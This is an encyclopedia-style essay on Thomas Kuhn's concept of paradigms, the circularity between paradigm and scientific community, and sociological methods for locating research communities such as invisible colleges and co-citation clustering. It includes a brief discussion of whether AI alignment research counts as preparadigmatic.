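# Kuhn's community-first account of paradigms, and whether AI alignment is many schools or a field without a paradigm

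## What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

In the philosophy of science, a paradigm is what the members of a scientific community share that lets them work together without arguing over first principles. In a narrower sense, it is a solved problem that they use as a model for solving others. Both senses come from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and then a philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time working on agreed foundations but occasionally replace them, so a science does not grow simply by adding one discovery to the next. The book is one of the most cited academic books of all time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. In a postscript dated 1969 and published in the second edition (1970), Kuhn divided the idea of a paradigm into parts and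 renamed them.

The idea of a paradigm came from a contrast Kuhn noticed between disciplines. He spent the academic year 1958–59 at a research centre in a community made up mostly of social scientists, who often and openly disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers, physicists, chemists and biologists seldom disagree about this, but Kuhn doubted that they had firmer or more permanent answers than the social scientists did. He concluded that they shared paradigms, by which he meant achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that for a time provide model problems and solutions.

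### Normal science, puzzles and revolutions

Most scientists spend almost all their time on what Kuhn called normal science, research that takes a field's foundations for granted because some earlier achievement has settled them for the time being. An achievement can do this if it is novel enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Principia* met both conditions. Newton had derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion and explained some irregularities in the moon's motion, but he had worked out few other applications, and those only roughly. For example, he treated the bob of a pendulum as a point, and he ignored every gravitational pull on the planets except the one between each planet and the sun.

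Newton's successors had work for more than a century. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss developed the mathematics of several bodies attracting one another at once. Experimenters built apparatus to measure quantities that nobody would have thought of measuring without Newton's theory, among them the gravitational constant, which Cavendish determined in the 1790s, about a hundred years after the *Principia*. Kuhn called this work "mopping-up", though he meant no insult. He thought scientists who confine themselves to a small range of problems can study some part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never reach.

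Kuhn calls the problems of normal science puzzles, and he meant the comparison with jigsaws and crosswords fairly literally. Someone doing a jigsaw knows that the pieces fit together and knows the rules, which are to use every piece, keep the plain sides down, and not force any piece into place. If the box holds random pieces from two different jigsaws, it is probably not a puzzle, because it may have no solution, and failing to find one would then not reflect badly on the solver. Whether a problem is a puzzle does not depend on its importance. Kuhn gives a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of pressing problems that are often not puzzles.

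Scientists who share a paradigm can pick out problems that they expect to be soluble. When a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory. For example, in the first half of the eighteenth century, mathematicians repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and a few proposed altering the inverse-square law of gravitation at small distances. That would have changed the rules and so created a new puzzle. The profession kept the law, and in 1750 one of its members worked out how to apply it successfully.

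Kuhn's readers disputed from the start whether most science is like this. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by bold conjecture and severe criticism. At a colloquium in London in 1965, he accepted that normal science exists and called it a danger, but denied that it is normal. He argued that few scientists in the historical record worked that way, and he named Darwin before the *Origin of Species* and the physicist Boltzmann as men who fit neither of Kuhn's types. He also thought that the picture of one ruling theory at a time fits astronomy but not the theory of matter, where at least three theories had competed since antiquity. Margaret Masterman, who worked in the computer sciences, took the other side in *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970). She thought the existence of normal science "crashingly obvious" to anyone who had tried to do actual research.

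On the first point, the two sides are partly discussing different scientists. Popper drew most of his evidence from scientists whom historians remember, while Kuhn's claim is about the everyday work of the rest. The theory of matter is a harder case for Kuhn, and his later answer depended on whether any one community had ever been responsible for that subject.

Normal science produces surprises without aiming at them. Some puzzles defeat the ablest people in the field, or an instrument gives readings that nobody can reconcile with the theory. Kuhn called such results anomalies. Scientists ignore or explain away most of them, usually with good reason, since most turn out to have ordinary solutions. If the troublesome ones accumulate, the community may lose confidence in its foundations, which Kuhn called a crisis. A scientific revolution occurs when the community replaces its theory with an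 incompatible one.

Optics went through two revolutions of this kind. Eighteenth-century physicists learned from Newton that light consists of material particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies. After the work of Young and Fresnel in the early nineteenth century, textbooks described light as a wave. After Planck and Einstein, they described it as photons, which behave in some respects like waves and in others like particles. Each time, physicists changed their minds about both the answers and which questions were worth asking. A new theory usually solves most of the problems the old one could, but seldom all of them. Kuhn also allowed for revolutions in communities of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people, which would look like ordinary progress to an outsider.

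### The trouble with the word

Kuhn used "paradigm" in many senses. The philosopher Dudley Shapere, who reviewed the book in 1964, found the term mysterious, vague and ambiguous, as Kindi reports in *Kuhn's Paradigms*. Masterman, who admired Kuhn, compiled a subject index of the book and counted "not less than twenty-one" senses of the word. Kuhn reported her count as twenty-two. Her list includes a recognised scientific achievement, a textbook, an analogy, a source of tools, a myth and a general theory of knowledge.

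The count of twenty-one senses is a little unfair. One sense is "a set of political institutions", but the sentence it comes from only compares the effect of a crisis on institutions with its effect on paradigms. Another is a pack of playing cards from a psychology experiment. Masterman granted that some entries might only explain others, and she sorted them into three groups. Metaphysical paradigms are sets of beliefs or ways of seeing the world. Sociological paradigms are achievements that a community recognises, together with the related working habits. Artefact paradigms are things a scientist can use to solve a puzzle, such as a textbook, an instrument or a worked analogy.

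She complained that Kuhn's philosophical critics had attacked only the metaphysical kind of paradigm, when the important kind was the artefact. She inferred that scientists can have a concrete achievement to work from, and the habits that come with it, before they have a theory. On her reading, then, a young field that lacks an agreed theory may still have a paradigm.

Kuhn accepted most of the complaint. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, an essay from about the same time as the postscript, he joked that if his book had an index, its most consulted entry would read "paradigm, 1–172, passim". He blamed his own careless style for most of the variety Masterman found in his use of the word. For example, he had sometimes called Newton's laws a paradigm, sometimes part of a paradigm and sometimes paradigmatic. Editing could fix that and would leave two different uses.

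Kuhn introduced the term disciplinary matrix for the broad use of paradigm. It means the whole set of commitments that a scientific community shares, which explains why its members communicate so easily and agree so often in their professional judgments. Its main components are symbolic generalizations (formulas or law-like statements that members use without question), models (shared analogies, or beliefs about what the world contains), values (such as a preference for accurate, quantitative predictions) and exemplars. Kuhn said the list was incomplete. He also admitted that he had defined paradigm and community in terms of each other.

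A paradigm in the narrow sense is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem that a community uses as a model for solving further problems. Students encounter exemplars in laboratories, in exams and at the ends of textbook chapters, and researchers encounter more in journals. Kuhn thought that exemplars distinguish small communities from one another more than anything else in the disciplinary matrix does. For example, solid-state physicists and field theorists both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but share only its more elementary applications.

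### An exemplar at work

According to Newton's second law of motion, force equals mass times acceleration, or f = ma. Kuhn pointed out in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* that physicists hardly ever apply the law in that form.

Take a body in free fall. The only force on it is its weight, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its acceleration is the second derivative of the distance s with respect to the time t. The law becomes:

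mg = m d²s/dt²

Now take a simple pendulum, a small weight that swings on a string. Here s is the distance along the arc from the lowest point, and θ is the angle between the string and the vertical. The string pulls at right angles to the motion and so does not change the speed. Only the part of the weight that acts along the arc matters, and it pulls the bob back toward the lowest point, which accounts for the minus sign:

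mg sin θ = −m d²s/dt²

The law f = ma becomes two equations for a pair of connected oscillators, and its form for a gyroscope is hard to recognise. Kuhn therefore called it a sketch of a law. Algebra alone cannot turn f = ma into the pendulum equation, because someone first has to look at the pendulum and see which forces count and in which direction.

Physics students often run into this gap when they read a chapter, feel that they have understood it perfectly, and then cannot do the problems at the end. Kuhn observed that they usually get through by discovering that the new problem is like one they have already solved. Once they see the likeness, they know how to write the equation. He thought this ability to see likenesses that the community accepts is the main thing students gain from doing problems.

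Researchers work the same way, sometimes without the general law. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and came to see a pendulum whose bob is a single point as a similar case. Huygens then treated a real pendulum, whose mass is spread out, as a set of Galileo's point pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by finding a way to treat the water like Huygens's pendulum, according to Kuhn without using Newton's laws.

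Kuhn partly agreed with the objection that students and researchers must be following rules, even if they cannot state them, and that a patient observer could write the rules down. An observer could probably construct a set of rules to fit everything a community had done so far. But the observer could construct several such sets, and they might give different answers in the next case.

His example was Ohm's law, I = V/R, which relates current, voltage and resistance. Suppose one philosopher defines resistance as voltage divided by current, and another defines it by the reading of a Wheatstone bridge, an instrument for measuring resistance. Both definitions fit past practice. Then an experimenter applies higher voltages than anyone has used before, and the ratio of voltage to current drifts. By the second definition, she has found an exception to Ohm's law. By the first, there can be no exceptions,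 and she has found that resistance varies with voltage. Her colleagues would do different experiments next depending on which definition they used. Kuhn conceded that an adequate set of rules might still exist, but the example shows why it is risky to credit a community with rules that its members have never stated and may not use.

By the same argument, identifying an exemplar in a new field requires finding a solved problem and later work modelled on it. A formula that everyone in the group repeats is weak evidence. Kuhn imagined a sociologist who hears physicists say "f = ma" and learns almost nothing about what they mean by it.

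### AI alignment and the word "preparadigmatic"

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Its researchers often call it preparadigmatic, usually meaning that it has no agreed concepts, problems and methods. The word goes back to Kuhn, who in 1962 wrote of a "pre-paradigm" period in which rival schools compete and each writer has to rebuild the subject from its foundations. He saw acquiring a paradigm as a sign that a field had matured. On that reading, calling alignment preparadigmatic means that it has not yet acquired its first paradigm.

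Dividing the word into two senses makes this less clear. Alignment researchers may share no disciplinary matrix, while smaller groups among them each train newcomers on their own solved problems and model new work on them. In 1969, Kuhn conceded that the schools of an unsettled field already have paradigms. His two accounts therefore differ on whether a field without consensus has no paradigm or several. The answer matters a good deal for how one describes alignment and for what one would expect its researchers to gain or lose by agreeing.

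## Identifying a scientific community before its paradigm

In the first edition of *Structure*, Kuhn defined a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share, and a scientific community as a group of people who share a paradigm. These definitions are circular, so a reader cannot use them to identify either a community or its paradigm without already knowing the other.

In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn maintained that both statements are defensible as empirical generalizations, which evidence about scientists could support or undermine. But his book had also used them as definitions, and he conceded that this had "at least a few vicious consequences". He did not list them there, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a historian finds some chemists who trained together and write to each other constantly, but who disagree about what counts as a good experiment. If the claim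 that communities share paradigms is empirical, these chemists are evidence against it. If sharing a paradigm is part of what "community" means, the historian has found two communities where she expected one, and no disagreement among the chemists, however deep, could count against Kuhn.

Kuhn did not think that every circular argument is harmful, and at the end of the 1969 postscript he defended another one. He had used scientists' behaviour as evidence for his theory of science, and had then used the theory to say how scientists ought to behave. He argued that the theory had consequences beyond the observations he started from, and that it had already helped him explore how scientists behave. The same test works for communities and paradigms. The link between them is informative rather than empty if an observer can identify a community from one set of facts and then learn something about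 it from a different set.

### Finding the group first

Kuhn wrote in the postscript that if he were rewriting the book, he would open it with the community structure of science. He described communities at several levels. The broadest includes all natural scientists, and below it are the professions, such as physics, chemistry, astronomy and zoology. You can usually tell who belongs to a profession from the subject of their highest degree, the professional societies they belong to and the journals they read, though a few people at the edges will be hard to place. Much the same information will separate organic chemists from other chemists, and radio astronomers from other astronomers.

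Identifying a community becomes difficult one level further down, among the small specialties that Kuhn regarded as the real producers of scientific knowledge. His example was the phage group, a loose network of biologists who from the 1940s studied heredity in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Two of its founders, Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, had trained in physics and medicine respectively, so sorting scientists by degree would have separated them. Kuhn asked how an outsider could have picked out the group before it became famous.

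Kuhn had good reason to specify "before". He was trying to break the habit of finding a community through its achievement. Once a group is famous, anyone can list its members by working back from the discovery that made it famous to the people involved. That method would be no use for a young field whose achievements are still in doubt.

For groups of this size, Kuhn proposed looking at who attends the same summer institutes and special conferences, who receives drafts before publication, who writes to whom, and who cites whom. One can also ask scientists directly. Kuhn observed that most working scientists can say at once which community they belong to, and that they take it for granted that each specialty has a more or less definite membership. He predicted that these methods would identify communities of about a hundred people, sometimes considerably fewer. Sociologists had begun to produce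 results, many of them still unpublished, but Kuhn described the intuitive idea of a community and left the measurements to others.

He also expected the groups to overlap. The most able scientists in particular tend to belong to several communities, either at once or one after another, and Kuhn thought that they adjust their way of thinking as they move between them. An observer therefore cannot assign each scientist to a single community, or treat two communities as one because they share a few members.

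Kuhn describes the members of a typical scientific community as having had similar educations and absorbed the same technical literature. They regard themselves, and others regard them, as responsible for a set of shared goals, including training their successors. They communicate with each other fairly fully and usually agree on professional matters. Communication with outsiders is harder and often ends in misunderstanding, because other groups focus on different things.

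Kuhn identifies such a group before asking what explains its members' agreement, which he looks for in their disciplinary matrix and exemplars. The observer searches the group's textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises for solved problems that keep coming up. Kuhn had already described this search in 1962. He later added the instruction to identify the group before examining its materials.

### A paradigm belongs to a group, not a subject

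By 1969, Kuhn agreed with historians that a scientific community cannot be identified by its subject matter. In 1962 he had often written as though "physical optics", "electricity" and "heat" must name communities because they name subjects, and historians repeatedly told him that this does not work. The essay *T.S. Kuhn*, subtitled *From Revolutionary to Social Democrat*, also suggests identifying a community by its subject, such as the behaviour of bees or the large-scale evolution of the universe.

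Kuhn's plainest example is physics, which he says had no community of its own before the middle of the nineteenth century. That community formed when parts of two older ones merged, one in mathematics and the other in natural philosophy, known in France as *physique expérimentale*. Asking what paradigm governed physics in 1750 therefore means asking about a group that did not exist. Kuhn's own account of eighteenth-century "physicists" looking for the pressure of light needs some correction on this point.

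Different communities studied heat at different times, and sometimes several did at once, but none specialized in it. Electricity, by contrast, had rival groups within one subject. In his reply to critics in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Kuhn noted that the French electricians of the early nineteenth century formed a school that included almost none of their British contemporaries. A historian who looked for the paradigm of "electricity" in those years would be grouping together people who worked in different ways.

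Kuhn's answer to Popper's objection that no single theory of matter had ever dominated depends on identifying communities first. The philosopher John Watkins made the same objection, and Paul Feyerabend made a similar one about nineteenth-century physics, in which mechanical, phenomenological and field-based approaches coexisted. Kuhn accepted these descriptions but denied that they were counterexamples. He argued that many groups of specialists used theories of matter as tools, but that no group had the theory of matter as its own subject. Different groups sometimes chose different tools and criticised each other's choices. Similarly, economists and epidemiologists both use statistics, and a quarrel between them about statistical methods would not show that either field lacks foundations.

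The reply is good if the historical claim behind it is true, but Kuhn asserted that claim more than he documented it. His dates also varied. In the postscript, theories of matter were no group's specialty until about 1920, but in the reply to his critics edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, he says this lasted until "the last thirty years", or around 1940. Testing the claim would require looking for people who trained students in the theory of matter, published mainly for each other and treated the subject as their responsibility. If such a group existed in, say, 1880 and its members disagreed about first principles, Popper's objection would stand.

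Kuhn's second defence was that even a single community need not agree about matter. His example was chemistry in the first half of the nineteenth century. John Dalton's atomic theory had given chemists several laws that they used every day. By the law of constant proportions, a compound always contains the same elements in the same proportions by weight, so water has about eight grams of oxygen to every gram of hydrogen. By the law of multiple proportions, when two elements form more than one compound, the weights of one that combine with a fixed weight of the other are in simple ratios. Twelve grams of carbon combine with sixteen grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and with thirty-two in carbon dioxide, a ratio of one to two.

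Chemists could base their work on these laws and still disagree, at times vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Kuhn concluded that how much a community needs to agree on depends on what it does. Without constant proportions, analysts would have lost a basic means of telling a compound from a mixture, but they could weigh samples and check each other's results whether or not they believed in atoms.

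Chemistry is the most convincing of Kuhn's cases, because a chemistry community existed and disagreed about something that looks fundamental. But if Kuhn could wait for a dispute to break out and then declare its subject inessential, no dispute could ever count against his account. Avoiding this requires working out beforehand, from the members' daily work, which agreements that work depends on. This is possible for chemical analysis, but would be much harder for a field whose members do not yet agree on what the daily work is.

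### Revolutionary for whom?

If a paradigm belongs to a group, then a revolution does too. In *Kuhnian revolutions revisited*, the philosopher Wray (2006) argues that this shift of focus from theories to research communities is an important part of Kuhn's account that readers often overlook. People regularly asked Kuhn whether a development had been normal or revolutionary, and he often had to say that he did not know. By 1969 he thought one first had to specify which community the question was about.

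The discovery of oxygen was a revolution for chemists because Lavoisier's version of it came with a new theory of combustion and acidity. Mathematical astronomers could accept the new gas without revising their other views, unless, like Laplace, they also worked on chemistry and heat. A crisis in one specialty can also come from work done in another, and Kuhn gives the electron microscope and Maxwell's laws as examples.

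Kuhn used the idea to answer an objection from Watkins. Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's laws, because the planets pull on one another and so do not move in exact ellipses. Yet astronomers had been content with Kepler's laws before Newton, and Watkins took this as a revolution without a crisis. Kuhn replied, in the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited, that the change from Kepler's orbits to Newton's may not have been a revolution for astronomers. Most of them already explained the shape of orbits by mechanical causes, so they could account for the departures from an ellipse with a small adjustment. The revolution took place in mechanics, where people had known since the acceptance of Copernicus that something was badly wrong.

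Kuhn offered separate evidence that astronomy and mechanics were different communities. Without it, moving the crisis to a neighbouring field could easily be an evasion. He wrote that mathematical astronomers mentioned mechanics in passing in their prefaces but made little use of it in the work that followed. A historian can check this against their writings without having any view about revolutions. Kuhn admitted that he lacked the evidence to be sure that astronomers had not gone through a revolution.

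### The mathematical and experimental traditions

Kuhn gave a fuller demonstration in a 1976 essay, *Mathematical versus Experimental Traditions in the Development of Physical Science*, which grew out of a problem he had met as a teacher. The experimental fields had hardly existed in antiquity, and their history did not fit into the same story as that of the older sciences. In a one-year survey course, he found it best to follow the older sciences up to Newton in the autumn, then go back in the spring to the start of the seventeenth century and begin again with Bacon, Boyle and the experimenters.

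In the essay, Kuhn called the older group the classical physical sciences. They included astronomy, mechanics and optics, long-established mathematical fields that scholars thoroughly rebuilt in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He called the newer group Baconian, after Francis Bacon. It covered the study of electricity, magnetism, heat and much of chemistry. Baconian researchers used instruments to create conditions that would not occur naturally, and they typically produced long compilations of experimental results. Kuhn held that the two groups remained distinct well into the nineteenth century, which is why he could date the physics community so late.

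The division changed the answer to the question of whether technology and the economy shaped early modern science. In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton had argued that technical and economic problems, such as building warships, affected what scientists of the period chose to study. The historian Rupert Hall replied that scholars had made the Scientific Revolution among themselves, with craftsmen and commerce playing little part. Both men treated "science" as one thing. The historian Klein (2016), in *Kuhn in the Cold War*, reads Kuhn's essay as an attempt to find a middle position between them. Kuhn accepted that technology and the economy had a large effect on the Baconian sciences, but held that they had almost none on the classical ones.

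Klein is critical of the compromise. She points out that Kuhn called the Baconian sciences "underdeveloped" before the nineteenth century and described their practitioners as amateurs, with chemistry as an exception. On her reading, Kuhn applied Merton's account to the fields he did not count as science in the full sense, and Hall's to the rest. She also doubts that paradigms structured compilations of experiments.

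Her criticism matters for the method as well as the politics. Kuhn seems to have separated his two groups largely by their methods and aims, and much less by who had studied with whom or who read whose books. The essay is therefore good evidence that a single subject name can cover two traditions, but weaker evidence that anyone can find the groups before looking at the content of their work. How the two traditions merged also remains rather unclear. Pickstone, another historian who took up the essay, remarks that as far as he knows Kuhn never studied the places where the mathematical and experimental traditions met and produced new kinds of work, though he could have.

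### Is the circle broken?

Kuhn describes a scientific community partly through facts about contact, such as where its members trained, what they read, whom they write to and whom they teach. An observer could record these without understanding the science. Kuhn's description also includes facts about agreement. Members draw many of the same lessons from their literature, and their professional judgment is relatively unanimous. Kuhn then introduces the disciplinary matrix to explain why they agree. But an observer who used agreement to decide who was in the group could not then report that agreement as a finding.

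The 1969 description is therefore still circular, but less so, and the circularity can be avoided. The observer can draw the community's boundary using contact alone and measure agreement afterwards. The claim that people who train together, read the same things and send each other drafts also judge research in the same way is then empirical, and it could be false. A group's members might meet every summer and cite each other constantly, yet be unable to agree on what would count as a result.

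This repair has a drawback when there are rival schools. Members of competing schools read one another closely, if only to find mistakes, and Masterman noted that Kuhn had described early schools as aiming their publications mainly at each other. A citation map could easily show two such schools as a single dense cluster. Shared workplaces can mislead in the same way. Pickstone points out that natural history museums around 1800 supported both natural history and, in some cases, comparative anatomy, which he regards as different kinds of science. He therefore prefers to sort scientists by their projects and traditions rather than by where they worked.

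Records of who taught whom would help distinguish rival schools, and so would a difference of country, as with the French and British electricians. But evidence of contact, such as an attendance list, can only identify candidate schools. Confirming them requires reading their papers, because a school is by definition a group whose viewpoint is incompatible with those of its rivals.

Masterman raised a different difficulty in her essay in Lakatos and Musgrave. The essay dates from 1966, three years before the postscript, so she was not answering the new procedure, but her argument applies to it. In its sociological sense, a paradigm is an achievement that a community already recognises. She asked how scientists in a new field could know that what they are following will turn out to be a paradigm, since they would have to know already that they were following one. She allowed that someone who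 watched new sciences form, rather than relying on the history of old ones, might avoid this problem in practice. But she asked how even that observer would know she was looking at paradigms, "as opposed to other things".

Masterman concluded that one has to define a paradigm without using sociology. She did so with her artefact sense of the term, in which a paradigm is the thing scientists use to solve puzzles. It begins as a trick or technique that works, together with the insight that it applies to the field. One can understand this definition without knowing who belongs to the scientific community.

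She was right that finding a community does not tell the observer what an exemplar is, but this is less damaging to Kuhn's account than it sounds. A linguist who wants to know which dialects people speak in a mountain region can first record who talks to whom, then listen to each group. The linguist needs to know in advance what a dialect is, but not which dialects the groups speak or how many there are. Similarly, Kuhn's observer must already know what an exemplar is, but can leave open whether the group has one.

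Another of Masterman's remarks is more troubling for a purely social method. She complained that normal science sometimes sets in too early, when followers of a fashion imitate each other without checking that the technique suits the problem. She thought this was happening all around her in the newer sciences, especially where people could use computers to give an impression of efficiency. From outside, such a group would look much like any other scientific community, because its members would share training, go to the same conferences and copy the same model. The only difference would be whether the model solved any puzzles.

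### What comes first, and in what sense

Which comes first, the community or the paradigm, depends on whether one is defining the terms, looking for examples or explaining what scientists do. Much of the confusion about the circle comes from treating these as one question.

The community has to be defined before the disciplinary matrix, because the matrix is a set of commitments that a community shares. This works as long as the community can be defined without mentioning the matrix, and therefore without mentioning what its members agree on. By contrast, Masterman could define the role of exemplars in solving puzzles without first identifying a community.

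Kuhn's proposal is strongest as advice about where to look. Starting with the group keeps a historian from assuming that every subject has its own community, or from treating everyone who admires a famous result as a school. It also allows for the unwelcome finding that the group's members share very little, which a historian who began with a paradigm could never discover.

Kuhn identifies a community before its paradigm, but in explanation he reverses the order and uses the disciplinary matrix to explain why the group's members agree. An achievement may also be older than the community that forms around it, as Newton's *Principia* was older than the Newtonians. Newton's followers trained students on his solutions, and those students trained others. These exemplars held the group together, and the group kept them in use. This circularity is not a problem, because the causes and effects follow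 one another in time.

If the only evidence that people share a disciplinary matrix is that they agree, then saying they agree because they share one explains nothing. Kuhn offered a way past this in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*. He observed that members of a community can often agree on which form of an equation a new problem calls for, although none of them has seen that form before. This suggests that they learned something from earlier problems that carries over to new ones, rather than just memorising the same answers. An outsider could test this by giving the same new problem to people who had trained on different examples.

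### Communities as groups of speakers

In his later work, Kuhn compared scientific communities to language communities and distinguished them by their shared vocabularies. The idea is already present in his 1969 writings. Scientists learn many of their words from the same exemplars that teach them to see likenesses, and a revolution changes which things they count as alike. Astronomers before Copernicus called the sun and the moon planets, along with Mars, but not the earth. After Copernicus, they kept the word "planet" but grouped the earth with Mars.

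A dispute in chemistry shows how this can affect an argument. According to Lakatos and Musgrave's text of his reply, Kuhn used to tell his students that alloys were compounds before Dalton and mixtures afterwards. Around 1800, Claude Berthollet held that the proportions of the elements in a compound can vary, while Joseph Proust held that they are fixed. If Berthollet called a substance with variable proportions a compound, Proust could reply that it was a mixture. More weighing would not have settled the matter, because they disagreed about what counted as a compound. Kuhn thought agreeing on definitions would not have settled it either, because people learn such words partly from examples and cannot fully define them.

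Kuhn believed that people in this position can still understand each other. They share their everyday language and most of their scientific language, and they can learn to translate the rest. He advised them to look for terms that cause no difficulty within either group but regularly cause trouble between the two. Translation is slow, and a person can finish it without becoming comfortable in the new language. Kuhn thought that many physicists who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age were fully persuaded by the new theory but used it like a foreign language for the rest of their lives.

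Identifying communities by vocabulary rather than agreement has the advantage that an observer does not have to assume members hold the same opinions, since people who speak the same language can disagree about almost anything. Vocabulary is also central to Wray's criteria for a scientific revolution. On his reading of Kuhn, a change is revolutionary if scientists reclassify things, if disappointment with existing practices set the change off, and if the field's shared standards cannot resolve the dispute.

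The old problem returns in a milder form. If scientists acquire their vocabulary from exemplars, then sorting them by vocabulary partly sorts them by exemplar. An observer can reduce this problem by recording where communication breaks down before trying to explain why. This takes care because rival groups mostly use the same words, which Kuhn warned makes it very easy to miss a change in how the words are used. Counting the terms in Proust's and Berthollet's papers might well put the two chemists in the same community. It would be better to ask each of them what the other would call a particular piece of bronze, and why. Kuhn thought that people in rival groups could become good at predicting each other's answers, provided they stopped attributing the strange ones to error or madness.

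## How sociologists have located research communities

Kuhn left measuring scientific communities to sociologists, and a few of them had started before he wrote the postscript. Diana Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalled that American sociologists had little interest in science in the late 1960s. Much of the impetus came from outside the discipline, from Kuhn's book and from the work of Derek de Solla Price, who brought several researchers, including Crane and Nicholas Mullins, together at a small conference in his office at Yale. They wanted to know whether scientists in a research area form social groups or simply read each other's papers.

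Price used the name "invisible college" for a group of scientists who work at different institutions but keep in close contact. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, quotes his description from 1963. Members sent each other drafts and news of results they expected soon. They also travelled a circuit of research centres and summer schools, so that over a few years everyone who mattered had worked with everyone else. Price thought such a group could have at most about a hundred members, because personal contact cannot hold a larger one together.

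Price (1965) got a similar number from citations. He found that recent papers form clumps, with many citations inside each clump and fewer between clumps. A typical clump seemed to be the work of about a hundred authors, within a factor of two, and he thought it was often the field's invisible college. Kuhn also estimated that a specialty has about a hundred people. According to Harvey, though, Kuhn used the idea of the invisible college when he revised his account, so the two estimates are not independent and their agreement is weaker support for Kuhn than it seems.

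### Asking scientists about their contacts

In 1969, Crane published a direct test of whether invisible colleges exist. She sent questionnaires to scientists who had published on the same problem and asked about their professional relationships with other scientists. She reasoned that a research area has a social organization if its scientists have more ties with one another than with outsiders, and if some take part in the area more than others.

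The scientists were rural sociologists who studied how farming innovations spread. The Science and Society Blog's *Diana Crane* (2011), a summary of the paper, gives the sizes of the five groups she sorted them into. Those still working in the area were eight high producers with more than ten papers each in the area, 11 medium producers with between four and ten, and 33 "aspirants" with fewer than four. Those who had left were nine "defectors" with between four and ten papers and 86 "transients" with fewer than four.

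On the first test, the area did not look much like a community, since only 49% of the scientists' choices were people inside it. But they spread their outside choices widely, and only one outsider received more than ten mentions, so no group of outsiders could have influenced the area as much as its own leading members did.

Crane also looked at indirect ties, using a method from the sociologist James Coleman. It starts with a table that lists the scientists' names down the side and along the top, with a 1 wherever the person at the side names the person at the top. If Ann names Ben and Ben names Carla, but Ann doesn't name Carla, the table has no entry for Ann and Carla. Multiplying the table by itself, as a matrix, puts a 1 there, because Ann can reach Carla in two steps. Further multiplication finds longer chains. Crane found that a tie to even one highly productive scientist connected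 a less productive one to a large network. She compared the result to a social circle, in which people have common interests and acquaintances but nobody knows everyone.

This supports part of Kuhn's picture. The area had a centre, and its leading members trained newcomers by supervising theses, as Kuhn expected. But its edge was vague. It had 147 members if we count everyone in Crane's five groups, 52 if we count only those still active in the area, and 28 if we count only those with at least four papers. Kuhn had observed that scientists assume their specialty has a fairly definite membership, but more than half the people who had published in this area wrote a few papers and moved on.

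In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. According to Harvey, she concluded that researchers form small groups with strong informal ties, and that ideas enter and leave these groups through members' weaker ties to people in other fields. She later described her general model of how research areas grow as speculative, because the data were very limited and each study had looked at a single point in time, but she thought most later studies had supported it.

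Harvey objects that this research showed that communicating groups exist but didn't explain how they produce knowledge. If sociologists assume that a science needs invisible colleges to grow quickly, they will infer that every fast-growing science has them. As with Kuhn's circle, the remedy is to identify contacts between scientists without using the growth as evidence for them.

In 1968 Mullins analysed the phage group, Kuhn's example of a community that is hard to find from outside. *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) connected the group with the origins of molecular biology. Mullins later developed a general account of how specialties grow. As Harvey's glossary describes it, a successful group begins as a cluster at one institution. Its students then become successful in their own right, and the cluster disperses because one institution can no longer contain it.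 Most groups never get that far, and success depends on whether the group has a research programme.

Mullins studied a group that was already famous, so his work does not answer Kuhn's question of how to identify a group before it becomes famous. His remark about failure is more useful here, because if only a minority of close-knit groups have a research programme, finding a close-knit group is no evidence that it has one.

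### Counting shared citations

Questionnaires are slow, and the sociologist has to decide whom to send them to. Citations let sociologists start without a list of names. Henry Small (1973), in *Co-citation in the scientific literature*, defined the co-citation count of two papers as the number of other papers that cite both. The count can rise as new papers appear, so it reflects how researchers currently use the two papers.

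To turn these counts into groups, the analyst chooses a minimum count and links every pair of papers whose count reaches it. Papers connected by a chain of links form a cluster. For example, six papers, A to F, might have these counts: AB 9, BC 8, AC 7, DE 9, EF 8, DF 6 and CD 4. No later paper cites any other pair together.

| Minimum count | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All seven pairs | One cluster of six papers |
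| 5 | All except CD | Two clusters, ABC and DEF |
| 9 | AB and DE | Two pairs, with C and F isolated |

The papers and citations are the same in every row. The analyst changed the minimum count, and the number of communities changed with it. At a minimum of 4, A and F are in the same cluster, although nobody has cited them together, because a chain of links through C and D connects them.

Any minimum from 5 to 8 gives the same two clusters, so the choice is not entirely arbitrary. This is a reason to try several minimums and report all the results. But someone who believes that the six papers come from one community can still say that 5 is too high, and the counts cannot disprove it.

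Suppose we add a seventh paper, G, a guide to a statistical test. Six later papers cite it with B, and six others cite it with E. At a minimum of 5 co-citations, all seven papers form one cluster, though the only new connection between the two groups is that both use the same test.

### The natural sciences in 1972

Small and his colleague Griffith tried the method on nearly all of natural science. *Mapping the Structure of Science*, a chapter of the book *Citation Indexing*, describes the study in detail. Small and Griffith used the *Science Citation Index* for the first quarter of 1972, which covered about 2,400 journals and some 867,600 references. From these they took the 1,832 documents with at least ten citations. Of the roughly 1.7 million possible pairs of these documents, only 20,414, or 1.2%, had been cited together in the same paper. They then clustered the documents at three minimum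 co-citation counts.

| Minimum count | Qualifying pairs | Clusters of three or more documents | Documents in largest cluster | Isolated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,067 | 44 | 801 | 522 |
| 6 | 791 | 47 | 200 | 1,238 |
| 10 | 213 | 18 | 72 | 1,639 |

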